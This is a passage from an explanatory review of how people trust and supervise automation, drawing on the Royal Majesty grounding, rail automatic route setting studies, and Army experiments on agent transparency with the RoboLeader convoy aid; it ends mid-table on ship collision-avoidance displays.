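The autopilot could not correct the drift because it worked from the same estimate. Normally, if wind pushed the ship west, the next satellite position would be west of the track and the autopilot would steer slightly east. Dead reckoning left out the sideways push, so the estimated position stayed on the track and the autopilot made no correction. The radar map also plotted the ship from this estimate.

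Two alarms should have guarded against a large error. One would sound if the receiver reported a position more than 200 metres from the planned track. At the average rate of drift, the ship passed that limit after about 13 minutes, but its estimated position never did. The other alarm would sound if the position reported by the receiver differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. After the receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed.

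Whenever the two positions agreed, the autopilot started its next calculation from the receiver's position. The second alarm could therefore catch a sudden jump in position, but it might have missed a slow drift even if the two calculations had used different instruments.

The receiver marked its data as invalid after the switch, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to read that marker. Its designers expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellites to send blank positions, stop sending data or repeat the same position. The receiver's manufacturer, Raytheon, had assumed that any connected device would check the marker. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to indicate that a position came from dead reckoning. Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* treats this as a faulty interface between two machines, because dead-reckoned positions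 passed through it as if they came from satellites.

### The cues that could have revealed the error

The officers had other sources of information about the ship's position, and some of them did not depend on the GPS receiver at all.

| Cue | What it could have told the officers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The letters SOL and DR on the GPS receiver | The receiver had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning | All the watch officers testified that they did not see the letters |
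| The receiver's alarm, a one-second series of chirps | The receiver had just switched modes | The officers probably could not hear it from the main console |
| The depth sounder | The water was much too shallow for the shipping lanes | Its alarm was set to 0 metres, and the second officer did not display the depth |
| BA, the buoy at the entrance to the lanes | The ship was not at the entrance | The chief officer took another buoy for it |
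| BB, the next buoy | The ship was not in the lanes | The second officer did not see it but told the captain that he had |
| The Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land | The ship's actual position | The officers treated it as a backup |
| The lookouts' reports of red lights and of blue and white water | Land and shallow water were near | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |

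The officers understood the letters on the receiver and had seen them on earlier voyages. They read the ship's position from the same small screen every hour to plot it on a paper chart, so they must have looked near the letters about 30 times. But the letters were much smaller than the coordinates, and the coordinates looked the same in either mode. The letters had also appeared during earlier spells of poor reception, which usually lasted a few minutes, and the NTSB suggests the officers may have learned to pay them little attention.

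Poor reception had usually set off the autopilot's position alarm too. The officers came to rely on this alarm, rather than the letters on the receiver, to know when the GPS was unreliable. The accident report calls this a primary/backup inversion, a term from a 1980 paper by Wiener and Curry, because it treats the letters as the primary indicator and the alarm as a backup. The officers' experience supported this reliance only for the kind of fault they had already met.

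The depth sounder's alarm normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water beneath the keel. The crew set it to 0 in port to stop it sounding continuously, and apparently nobody reset it after departure. At its usual setting, it could have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The chief officer's mistake about the buoy is easier to understand. At 18:45, he saw a radar target about 7 miles away, at the time, distance and bearing he expected for the BA buoy. It was probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of the BA buoy. By then, the wind had pushed the ship about 15 miles in the same direction, so the AR buoy appeared on the map where the BA buoy should have been. The radar did not depend on the GPS, but by coincidence it seemed to confirm the GPS position. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from identifying the buoy by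 eye, and he did not mention this to the captain or to the second officer who relieved him.

His testimony about the Loran-C receiver is harder to accept. He said he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the two positions about a mile apart. At a steady rate of drift, they should have been more than 14 miles apart. The Loran-C showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned on the voyage. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

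### Checks that could not lower trust

Investigators did not measure the officers' trust, but the testimony suggests that the officers considered the GPS better than the ship's other position equipment. Seeing a deviation on the map might have lowered that trust, but the fault prevented it from appearing, so the map gave them no reason to doubt the GPS.

The crew's checks may even have strengthened their trust. An observation is evidence that a system works only if it would be less likely had the system failed. The captain had required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand on a paper chart every hour, but they plotted the GPS position, which would have followed the planned track whether the receiver was using satellites or dead reckoning. When he visited the bridge, he compared the chart with the radar map, and the two agreed because both used the same receiver.

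Loran-C, water depth, radar measurements of the coast and the sight of a known buoy could each have provided an independent check on the GPS, because none of them shared its suspected fault. By the navigator's figures, the GPS and Loran-C should have agreed to within a mile near Bermuda and within about 500 metres near the US coast, so a 2-mile disagreement would have been a clear warning. The drift would have produced a disagreement that large after about four hours, give or take two hours for the normal difference between the receivers, leaving the crew more than a day to correct the course. The autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and did not compare them. The NTSB recommended that future systems compare independent receivers and alert the crew to large differences.

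The second officer did have some evidence against the GPS. He explained that he had reported seeing the buoy when he had not because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick it up. The missing buoy should have made him doubt either the GPS or the radar, and he doubted the radar. When people trust one source much more than the others, a conflict between them may lower their trust in the wrong one.

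### Whether the officers were complacent

The accident report gives considerable support to the view that the officers were complacent, meaning that they checked the system less than its reliability warranted. It lists their overreliance on the automation among the probable causes and describes their monitoring of the GPS as deficient throughout the voyage. The officers knew from earlier spells of poor reception that the GPS could fail, and comparing it with the Loran-C would have taken little effort. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, an article in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, argues that the report should have emphasized such basic navigation more and automation less.

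The officers still plotted the ship's position every hour, and the captain repeatedly visited or telephoned the bridge to ask about progress and the buoys. The main problem was their choice of checks, and the company had given them little help in choosing. Its written instructions required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not require officers to compare the two receivers. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training, and none of the officers had attended a formal course on the system. Degani argues that they could hardly have been expected to understand how it worked internally.

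In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstructed the accident from the crew's perspective and argued that automation creates new routes to error and delays the chances to detect and recover from it. The Royal Majesty fits this description well, since the fault occurred on the first afternoon and the first clear conflict with the outside world came the following evening. The delay explains why the error lasted so long, but not why the second officer ignored the conflict when it came.

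Complacency therefore explains some of the officers' conduct better than the rest. The navigator and the chief officer had little outside evidence of a problem, although they should have compared the receivers properly. The second officer missed an important buoy, misinformed the captain and then disregarded several reports from his lookouts. The captain's posted instructions told officers to call him if they failed to sight a navigation mark when expected. If the second officer had called, the captain would have had a reason to check the ship's position with the Loran-C. Even so, the NTSB concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly designed for the people using it.

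### False satellite positions since then

Ships still depend heavily on satellite positions, and extra receivers do not always prevent errors. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* describes an Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigation of the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar. In May 2022, one of the ship's three GPS units began giving false positions, probably because of an antenna fault. These appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the system that broadcasts the ship's position to others. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef.

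Satellite signals can also mislead a crew when the ship's equipment is working. On 9 May 2025, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which issues official warnings to shipping, said several vessels in the Red Sea had reported GPS interference. gCaptain reported that the disruptions lasted several hours. The MSC Antonia ran aground there the next day. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites private analysts who blame spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver calculate a false position. The ship's operator had not confirmed this, and the official warning establishes that there was interference in the area but not that it caused the grounding.

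Some of the false positions reported in the region in early 2025 were thousands of kilometres from the ship. A crew would notice an error that large, but a spoofed position that drifted slowly from the true one could look as normal as the Royal Majesty's map did. A second GPS receiver can reveal a loose cable on the first, but counterfeit signals may cause the same error in both. The crew would then need a check that does not use satellites, such as a radar distance to a known point on the coast.

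## Rail signallers and automatic route setting

Unlike the officers of the Royal Majesty, who were wrong about their ship's position, railway signallers are seldom wrong about where a train is, because equipment on the track detects which section each train occupies. But when two trains need the same track, signallers often don't know which one the automation will send first.

A signaller controls the trains in one area from a screen in a control centre. To set a route, she moves the points (the movable rails that guide a train onto one track or another) and clears the signals so the driver can proceed. Normally, only one train may occupy a section of track at a time. A safety system called the interlocking rejects any route that would conflict with one already set. When two trains need the same track at once, the signaller has to decide which goes first to keep delays low. Railway staff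 call this regulating.

### How the automation orders trains

Some British control centres have used automatic route setting (ARS) for much of this work since about 1989. Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, a doctoral thesis written while she worked at the infrastructure company Network Rail, describes how it operates:

1. Each day, ARS loads a timetable with the route and times of the trains in its area.
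2. When a train enters the area, ARS sets the route ahead of it.
3. ARS compares the trains to find conflicts, such as two trains that need to cross each other's path.
4. For each conflict, it calculates a weighted delay from each train's priority, its current lateness and its later movements in the timetable.
5. It immediately sets the route for the train that, by this calculation, will cause the least delay.

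ARS repeats its calculations every 10 seconds and does not make decisions in advance, so it has no fixed plan to display. The signaller sees a route on her screen only after ARS has set it. She can ask ARS why a train is waiting, but the answer may soon be out of date. One signaller told Balfe that ARS would report that a freight train was waiting for another train, then set the freight train's route 30 seconds later.

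### A late freight train at a junction

The following example is illustrative, with invented weights. An on-time passenger train and a freight train that is 20 minutes late are approaching a junction where their lines merge. If the freight train goes first, it delays the passenger train by three minutes. If the passenger train goes first, the freight train has to stop and pull away again, which delays it by another two minutes.

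Suppose ARS multiplies each delay by a weight. The weight starts at 3 for a passenger train and 1 for a freight train, and rises by 0.2 for every minute the train is already late. The two orders then score:

Freight train first: 3 minutes × 3 = 9

Passenger train first: 2 minutes × (1 + 0.2 × 20) = 10

ARS sends the freight train first because 9 is the lower score. The signaller expected the passenger train to go first, since that order causes less total delay and affects only a train that is already late. The result surprises her even though ARS has followed its rules.

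ARS may also look inconsistent. If the same freight train had been only 15 minutes late yesterday, sending the passenger train first would have scored 2 × 4 = 8, and ARS would have chosen that order. A signaller who doesn't know that lateness adds weight would see opposite decisions in what looks like the same situation. Real signallers have made similar complaints. In a 1999 interview that Balfe analysed, one described passenger trains braking while a late, heavy freight train crossed in front of them.

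Whether the signaller should trust ARS less depends on why she disagrees with its decision. If the railway wants very late trains to recover time, she should revise her expectations instead. But suppose a temporary speed limit beyond the junction means that the passenger train would really lose six minutes behind the freight train. The correct score for sending the freight train first would then be 18, but ARS would still calculate 9 if nobody had entered the speed limit. She would have good reason to trust its decisions at that junction less until the limit ended.

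She can respond in several ways:

| Response | What happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | ARS sets a route for one of the trains | Once it has set the freight train's route, cancelling it could turn a signal red in front of an approaching train |
| Inhibit ARS | She puts an electronic reminder on the freight train's signal, which stops ARS from setting a route past it | She may act too late, or forget to remove the reminder afterwards |
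| Set the route by hand | She sets the passenger train's route, and the interlocking blocks the conflicting one | She has to do it before ARS sets the other route |

She can also take the freight train out of ARS control or switch ARS off in that part of her area. Signallers often preferred reminders because they were quick to apply, but one signaller in the recordings was still too late and remarked that the route "has just called and caught me". Reminders were originally meant for safety, for example to keep trains away from people working on the track. One signaller worried that using them to regulate traffic would get people into the habit of removing them.

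### What signallers did on ordinary afternoons

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, compared signallers' trust in ARS with how they used it. A researcher observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. All were men who had worked with ARS for at least five years. Each session ran from 4:30 to 6 p.m., and the researcher recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. There were 24 sessions because three signallers were each on duty for two.

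On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 22% on activities unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading, and 9% intervening (range 1% to 19%). Most interventions used a trackball and lasted about eight seconds, so 9% of a session amounts to roughly 60 interventions, or one every minute and a half. Major disruption does not explain this frequency, since trains ran without problems in 13 sessions and with only minor ones in another eight. Only one signaller chose not to use ARS at all.

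Signallers were rarely inattentive for long, and none left his workstation for more than 2 minutes 55 seconds. They spent 27% of the time monitoring while sitting back and 21% monitoring while sitting up, and they sat up more often between interventions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers relax when they expect few decisions and pay closer attention when they may have to act. If so, less intensive monitoring may be a sensible way to manage effort rather than a sign of complacency.

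### Understanding compared with reliability, predictability and feedback

After the session, signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements on a five-point scale. Their answers to "I trust ARS" were neutral overall, though three strongly disagreed. Everyone agreed that ARS performed well in normal conditions, but their views of its performance during disruption were strongly negative.

The statement closest to the junction example was about whether signallers were confident that ARS was right when they were uncertain about its routing decision. According to Balfe's thesis, which reports the same sessions, the overall response was negative, but six signallers were confident. Signallers who spent more time on activities other than signalling were more likely to be confident.

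Balfe and colleagues compared each signaller with others at the same workstation to reduce the effect of differences in traffic. They tested whether the eight who intervened least had answered differently from the five who intervened most. The table shows the significant differences, calculated from the published test statistics and measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of answers within a group).

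| Statement | Factor | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how ARS works | Understanding | 1.6 |
| I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does | Understanding | 1.6 |
| I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to | Reliability | 1.4 |
| ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions | Feedback | 1.4 |
| ARS is very unpredictable | Predictability | 1.3 |
| I trust ARS | Overall trust | 1.4 |

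Signallers who intervened less agreed more with every statement except the one about unpredictability, which they agreed with less. They also had more faith that ARS would cope with situations they had no reason to expect it to handle. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how competently ARS signalled trains.

Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. The table gives only weak support for this ranking, because the gaps of 1.6 and 1.4 are close and the groups contain only eight and five people. The researchers also tested nineteen statements in three comparisons (monitoring, intervention and quiet time), and about three of these 57 tests would be significant by chance alone. Nine were significant, seven of them for intervention, so trust and intervention are probably related. But none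 of the nine would pass a strict correction for the number of tests.

In her thesis, Balfe suggests that signallers had similar views of ARS's competence but differed in how well they could understand and predict the system. If so, perceived competence could not explain why some signallers intervened more than others, though it may still have been important to all of them. Laboratory studies often find large effects of reliability because experimenters deliberately vary it, as Yang and colleagues did with their picture-recognition aid. If ARS had broken down far more often at one of the four centres, reliability would probably have helped explain the differences between signallers too.

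A signaller who knows how automatic route setting (ARS) weighs lateness can predict which conflicts it will resolve as she would, and leave those to it. Without that knowledge, she has to guard against an unwanted decision at every conflict. Balfe interviewed eight working signallers and two experts, and found that they knew ARS followed the timetable but had only a vague idea of how it resolved conflicts. This is partly because the nine-week signalling course did not cover ARS, and new staff learned to run their workstations without it.

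How predictable signallers find ARS depends partly on how well they understand it. Six of the 21 signallers disagreed that ARS would always make the same routing decision in the same circumstances, although it follows fixed rules. One interviewee found a simpler version, which followed the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts, very predictable. It once sent a train in a direction he did not expect, but when he checked the timetable, he found that the train's route had changed and ARS was correct. His experience suggests that simple rules make surprises easier to explain, but he was only one signaller.

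The result for feedback is harder to explain, because ARS does not display its intended routes to anyone. Signallers who intervened less may have queried it more often or found its answers more useful. Or they may have liked ARS and rated it more favourably on everything, including how well they understood it. The questionnaire measured only how well signallers thought they understood ARS. Airline captains were more confident in their understanding, but this did not help them explain surprises.

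### What the field evidence can and cannot establish

These signallers had used ARS for years, whereas participants in most of the robot experiments had spent less than an hour with the robot. Their decisions also delayed real trains, and the railway recorded who was responsible for each delay. The study is therefore better evidence of how trust works in an established job. It also shows that signallers could use ARS daily even though their overall trust in it was neutral, because they could rely on it for routine trains and take over when they doubted it.

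The interlocking probably made it easier for signallers to leave ARS switched on when they only partly trusted it. Several said that they trusted the interlocking more than ARS, because it would block an unsafe route whether ARS or a signaller had requested it. A bad decision by ARS could delay trains or send one the wrong way, but should not cause a collision. Operators might not be able to safely leave a partly trusted autopilot on without comparable protection.

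Intervention is an imperfect measure of distrust. Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse of ARS, but signallers had to step in for some tasks that it could not do, such as letting two trains share a platform. Leaving ARS alone does not always indicate trust either. One interviewee said he preferred not to stop a "stupid move" by ARS because the railway would attribute the delay to him if he did.

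The study also cannot show that better understanding causes signallers to intervene less. Intervening less could instead improve understanding, because a signaller who sets a route by hand never sees what ARS would have done and so has fewer chances to learn. Balfe gives an example from Edinburgh, where signallers at first preferred to work without ARS. After managers insisted that it stay on, the signallers became better at using it and seemed to prefer it. But the programming and timetable data had also improved, so practice may not have been the only cause.

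A single session may not reveal a signaller's usual behaviour. The researcher observed one signaller twice at the same workstation, with trains running smoothly both times, but he intervened much more in one session than in the other. Balfe and colleagues could not explain the difference. It weakens their suggestion that intervention depends mainly on the individual, and means that some signallers could have been in a different group if observed on another day. A stronger test would be to teach a randomly chosen half of the signallers how automatic route setting resolves conflicts, then observe everyone over several shifts.

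In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson had expert signallers use a simulator at three levels of automation: manual route setting, automatic routing along fixed paths, and ARS. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, during both normal and disrupted running, and performance varied least between signallers when they used ARS. However, some of the signallers Balfe interviewed had said that ARS made disruption harder to manage, because they had to restrain it while dealing with the original problem. The simulator results suggest that ARS can still reduce workload overall, but the experiment did not test how signallers' trust changed after ARS made a decision they disagreed with.

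### Working from the same plan

Swedish research cited by Balfe also found that automated tools surprised signallers with actions that contradicted their plans. To avoid this during disruption, signallers had to inhibit the automation and take manual control. The researchers proposed a system that would let signallers see how traffic was developing, so that they could prevent problems earlier.

Dutch signallers deal with disruption by changing the timetable, and the automation then routes trains to match. At the junction, a signaller would put the passenger train first in the timetable instead of racing to block the freight train's route. She and the automation would then be using the same plan, so if the freight train still went first, the cause would more likely be a fault or an incorrect entry than a difference in priorities.

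Air traffic controllers also decide the order in which vehicles move, but their automation generally does less than ARS. Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, in *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation*, explain that it mostly gives controllers information rather than suggesting or carrying out solutions. To find out what causes automation surprises, they reviewed research on airline cockpits, where automation is more advanced. Those findings may not transfer fully to controllers, because a pilot supervises one aircraft, while a controller who disagrees with one automated decision may have to revise the plan for several other aircraft.

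## Army displays for supervising ground vehicles and convoys

Railway signallers see which train their automation has favoured when the route appears on the screen, and they get a reason only if they ask. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have tested displays that show soldiers more about the robot vehicles they supervise. The researchers vary how much a display shows about a vehicle's condition, the reasons for its actions and what is likely to happen next. They then measure how much people trust the vehicle and, in some cases, how many of its mistakes people catch.

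### Three levels of transparency

The experiments build on the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the laboratory proposed in 2014. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Chen's model sorts display information by which of these three it supports.

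Suppose an unmanned supply truck is due at a checkpoint at 14:10 but turns off the planned road onto a farm track at 13:50. The table shows what a display could add at each level.

| Level | Kind of information | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Status, goals and current plan | On the farm track at 20 km/h, still bound for the checkpoint, with the new route drawn on the map |
| 2 | Reasoning | Camera shows floodwater on the road, deeper than the truck can cross, and the track is the shortest way round |
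| 3 | Projections and uncertainty | Expected at 14:16, with an 80% chance that the track is passable |

With level 1 alone, the supervisor can see that the truck has replanned and isn't drifting off the road, but she can't tell whether the new plan is sound. Level 2 gives her information she can check, for example against another vehicle's camera. Level 3 lets her warn the people at the checkpoint, and having seen the 80% figure, she should be less surprised if the truck gets stuck.

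The display can give a convincing reason for a detour even when the road isn't flooded. If mud on the lens looks like water, all three levels will show the same information as they would for a real flood, and the truck will take an unnecessary detour.

### Monitoring a ground vehicle

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the levels with 45 college students in three groups of 15. The students watched an icon of an unmanned ground vehicle travel across a map with a squad of soldiers. They answered questions about the vehicle during six scenarios but could not control it.

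The status group saw four symbols for the vehicle's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, each coloured green, yellow or red. The reasoning group also saw coloured areas on the map. Red areas marked possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and green ones marked fire support, clear communications or smooth ground. The projection group saw all of this plus the expected state of the four resources at the end of the route. For this group, the opacity of each area also showed whether the information about it was certain.

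The vehicle followed a fixed path, so there was no choice of route to explain. The coloured areas could show only why its communications had deteriorated, which is a limited version of level 2.

Students completed two trust questionnaires before and after the scenarios. One was an adapted scale of trust in automated systems, with 11 items rated from 1 to 7. On the other, students estimated what percentage of the time the robot would behave as desired.

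| Group | Trust in automation (11 to 77), before and after | Trust in the robot (0 to 100), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6, 52.7 | 65.6, 65.3 |
| Reasoning | 57.2, 60.7 | 75.3, 79.0 |
| Projection | 61.5, 60.1 | 73.8, 73.0 |

Only the reasoning group's trust rose. On the automation scale, the change in trust differed significantly across the three groups (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly from each other. The robot scale showed the same pattern, but the differences could easily be chance (p = 0.677). The rise was also small and only brought the reasoning group level with the projection group, which had started higher.

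In a third questionnaire, completed only at the end, students rated their trust in four stages of the vehicle's work: gathering information, analysing it, making decisions and acting. The status group gave the lowest ratings for every stage. But that group had also given the lowest ratings on both other scales before the scenarios began, so its display may not be the cause.

The extra information did not clearly improve comprehension, except where it supplied the answer. On the four questions that Boyce and colleagues compared across all groups, the average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed significantly overall, but again no two groups differed significantly from each other. On the question of why the vehicle's resources had fallen, the status group, whose display did not show the reason, scored 31%, while the reasoning group scored 86% and the projection group 79%. Students'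 workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, either during or after the scenarios.

Students also named the parts of the display they found useful. In the reasoning group, 11 of the 15 named the coloured areas. In the projection group, 12 named the current status symbols, three named the areas, and nobody named the predicted status or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues conclude that people given the most information relied on the simplest part of it.

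That is probably only half right. The projection group answered questions about hazards as accurately as the reasoning group did, so its members must have been reading the coloured areas too. They do seem to have ignored the predictions, but they had little need for them, because none of the eight questions was directly about the vehicle's future condition. The experiment therefore provides hardly any evidence about whether level 3 information is worth showing. Boyce and colleagues regard the study as a pilot because the groups were so small.

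Some other evidence suggests that people with a lot of information do not always pick the useful part. In *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015), participants chose routes for a team of soldiers on foot while conserving the team's energy. Those with the most information differed in which source they preferred, and many preferred sources unsuitable for completing the mission.

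### Accepting or rejecting a new route for a convoy

Two later experiments in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), with 60 participants each, let supervisors act on their trust instead of only watching a vehicle. Each participant was in charge of a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. The convoy followed a planned route through a town, and symbols on the map marked possible hazards such as roadside bombs, snipers or fog. A commander sent text messages that confirmed some of these hazards and reported that others had cleared.

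A software agent called RoboLeader proposed a detour 18 times over three missions of about half an hour each. Twelve of the proposals were right. In the other six cases, the convoy should have stayed on its route, for example because the hazard had already gone. The participant had to accept or reject each proposal while watching the vehicles' camera feeds for threats and answering the commander's questions. Lyons and colleagues recommended that robots request approval in this way before departing from a plan.

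Each experiment had three groups of 20 participants. RoboLeader gave one group its proposal without a reason. A second group also got the reason, such as a possible bomb. The third group got the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour or four hours. Both additions concern the agent's reasoning and neither is a projection, so the conditions do not match the three levels of Chen's model.

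In the first experiment, the participants' map showed hazards only on the planned route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the proposed detour, and RoboLeader's reasons included every hazard and its importance (high, medium or low).

| Experiment and group | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | Right proposals rejected (of 12) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no reason | 3.3 | 0.9 | 58.6 |
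| First, reason | 1.1 | 1.1 | 54.4 |
| First, reason and age | 2.7 | 0.8 | 61.6 |
| Second, no reason | 1.0 | 3.8 | 51.0 |
| Second, reason | 0.9 | 3.8 | 51.8 |
| Second, reason and age | 1.5 | 3.1 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, giving participants the reason cut their acceptance of wrong proposals by about two thirds, but adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. Both differences were significant. Participants varied a lot. Eight accepted all six wrong proposals, and six of those eight were in the group that got no reason.

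RoboLeader's reason probably helped because participants could compare it with what the commander had told them. If RoboLeader proposes a detour because of a bomb, but the commander has just reported it gone, the conflict is obvious. Without the reason, a participant has to work out which symbol on the map prompted the proposal and then remember the message about it.

The group that made the best decisions also trusted RoboLeader least. Its trust was significantly lower than that of the group that saw the age of the report, but not significantly lower than that of the group given no reasons, and the overall difference between the three groups was not significant. In the ground vehicle experiment, by contrast, trust rose only in the group given reasons. The two results are compatible if reasons help people match their trust to the system's reliability. Students watching the ground vehicle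 had no bad proposals to catch, while RoboLeader was wrong one time in three, and its reasons made the errors easier to notice. But the studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a possible explanation.

In the second experiment, reasons made no significant difference to decisions or trust. Wrong acceptances were already down to one in six without them, so there was little left to improve.

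### Whether wrong acceptances show complacency

Wright and colleagues treat accepting a wrong proposal as complacent behaviour, although someone can check everything and still reach the wrong answer. They did not directly measure how much participants checked, and they used eye tracking to estimate workload, not to see who had looked at the map before deciding.

They tried to tell the two apart by decision time, on the theory that a quick acceptance involves less thought. In the first experiment, wrong acceptances took 6.1 seconds on average in the group given reasons and about 8 seconds in the other two. By this measure, the group that made by far the fewest of these errors would oddly be the most complacent when it did make them. Only 11 people in that group accepted any wrong proposal, so its average may be unreliable.

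The participants who got no reason did not necessarily have blind faith in the agent, even though 3.3 of their six responses were scored as wrong acceptances. The researchers had told participants in the first experiment that the proposed detour would be at least as safe as the original route, so someone who wasn't sure whether a bomb was gone could sensibly accept the detour without putting the convoy in more danger. This can't explain why the three groups differed, since all of them had the same instruction.

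### Why more information does not steadily improve calibration

When the second experiment showed people more of the route, wrong acceptances among participants without reasons fell from 3.3 to 1.0. Wright and colleagues describe this fall as strong evidence that knowledge of the surroundings reduces complacency. But these participants also rejected about four times as many right proposals, so counting wrong acceptances alone makes showing more of the route look more successful than it was. Seeing hazards on the detour seems to have made them warier of every proposal, right or wrong.

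A better measure of calibration is how differently people treated right and wrong proposals:

gap = share of right proposals accepted − share of wrong proposals accepted

Someone who accepts everything has a gap of zero, as does someone who rejects everything. A perfect judge has a gap of 100 percentage points. For participants in the first experiment who got no reason, the gap is 93% − 54% = 39 points. The published averages give these gaps for all six groups:

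| Information from RoboLeader | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 39 | 52 |
| Reason | 72 | 53 |
| Reason and age | 50 | 49 |

Reasons helped a great deal when participants could see only the planned route. More information about the detour seems to have helped a little when participants had no reasons. Participants given both did worse than those given only reasons. The total number of correct decisions followed the same pattern, at 15.7 out of 18 with reasons in the first experiment and about 13.3 in every group in the second. A participant who accepted every proposal would have scored 12. Participants in the second experiment also took three to five seconds longer over each decision.

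Extra information improves calibration only if it helps the supervisor tell right proposals from wrong ones. The age of the report behind each proposal could have helped. Suppose RoboLeader makes 180 proposals, 120 right and 60 wrong, and that 12 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones are based on old reports. A proposal based on an old report then has a 12 in 42 chance of being right, or 29%, against 78% for one based on a newer report. A participant who knew this would reject proposals based on old reports and accept the rest. If the same proportion of right and wrong proposals were based on old reports, the chance would be 67% whatever the report's age, and knowing the age would not help.

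Wright and colleagues told participants what the age meant but not how to use it. They acknowledge this limitation and think the ambiguity encouraged people to defer to the agent. The precise figure may also have made RoboLeader look better informed, which would fit the higher trust ratings in that group. The second experiment has a related problem. When RoboLeader lists a bomb, a sniper and fog, a message that the bomb has gone is no longer enough to choose a route, because the participant still has to weigh what remains on both.

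The workload ratings give little support to the alternative explanation that participants had too much to read. In the first experiment, people who saw the age of the report felt less time pressure than those who saw only the reason (46 against 62 out of 100) and less frustration (34 against 49). In the second, average workload was lowest in the group with the most text, though not significantly so. Wright and colleagues suggest that these participants had partly disengaged from the task, which would make it feel easier. One result from the second experiment does point to too much reading. The group that saw the ages spotted about 40 threats on the cameras, against 48 for the group that saw only reasons, a difference of borderline significance.

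### Differences between people

If overload were the main problem, the extra information should have hurt people with less working memory most. In the second experiment, people who scored lower on a memory test accepted more wrong proposals, but memory accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Wright and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of memory depended on how much RoboLeader explained. In the first experiment, memory made no significant difference to how often people rejected wrong proposals.

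Participants also completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, which is supposed to identify people prone to complacency. Scores did not predict decisions in the first experiment. In the second, high scorers rejected fewer wrong proposals, mainly in the two groups that received reasons. They also trusted RoboLeader less than the others did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Lee and See had reported an experiment in which high scorers on such a scale were better at catching failures, so it is unclear what these questionnaires measure.

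The scores do matter for interpreting the second experiment, because chance had distributed them unevenly. Fifteen of the 20 people who received reasons without ages were high scorers, against eight of those who received no reason. The average scores were 39.1 and 35.0. Across the whole experiment, each extra point on the questionnaire went with 0.276 fewer correct decisions, so the imbalance alone could have cost the group with reasons:

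(39.1 − 35.0) × 0.276 ≈ 1.1 correct decisions out of 18

In the first experiment, explanations raised the number of correct decisions by 1.6. The second experiment could have largely missed a benefit of roughly that size. The correction is crude because it comes from a relationship that did not appear in the first experiment, but it is a reason not to conclude that explanations are useless to people who can see the whole route.

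In the first experiment, people who were good at mentally rotating objects made more correct decisions than others in the group that received the reason, but about the same number in the other two groups. A reason refers to something on the map, and some people may find it easier than others to connect the two. Again, the difference in the effect between groups was not statistically significant.

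The comparison between the experiments also has weaknesses. Different people took part in each, and for the groups that received reasons, both the map and the content of the reasons changed. Only the comparison between the groups without reasons isolates the effect of showing hazards on the detour. Within each experiment, adding its age to a reason gave participants one particular fact that they did not know how to use. That cannot show that information generally becomes harmful beyond some point, just as Trujillo's drone displays could not show that added detail makes no difference.

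RoboLeader was right two thirds of the time in every condition, so neither experiment could test whether giving reasons raises trust in a reliable agent and lowers it in an unreliable one.

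## Ships, aircraft and driverless taxis that change course on their own

RoboLeader could not divert its convoy until a participant accepted the proposal. Some automated ships, aircraft and taxis turn without waiting for approval, because it might come too late. These turns are a normal part of their operation, so a supervisor can't treat every departure from the route as a warning sign. She has to judge whether a particular turn suits the hazard, and sometimes notice that a vehicle has failed to turn when it should have.

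### What the ship displays showed

At sea, a supervisor can judge a turn against the international collision regulations (COLREGs), which determine which of two ships must keep clear. When two powered ships are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, and the other normally holds its course and speed.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed displays for a person who supervises a ship that applies these rules by itself. They divided the ship's processing into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A supervisor probably wants to know first whether the ship can avoid the collision, so the researchers started with the decision and worked backwards. Each display kept the information from the previous one.

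| Display | What it added |
|---|---|
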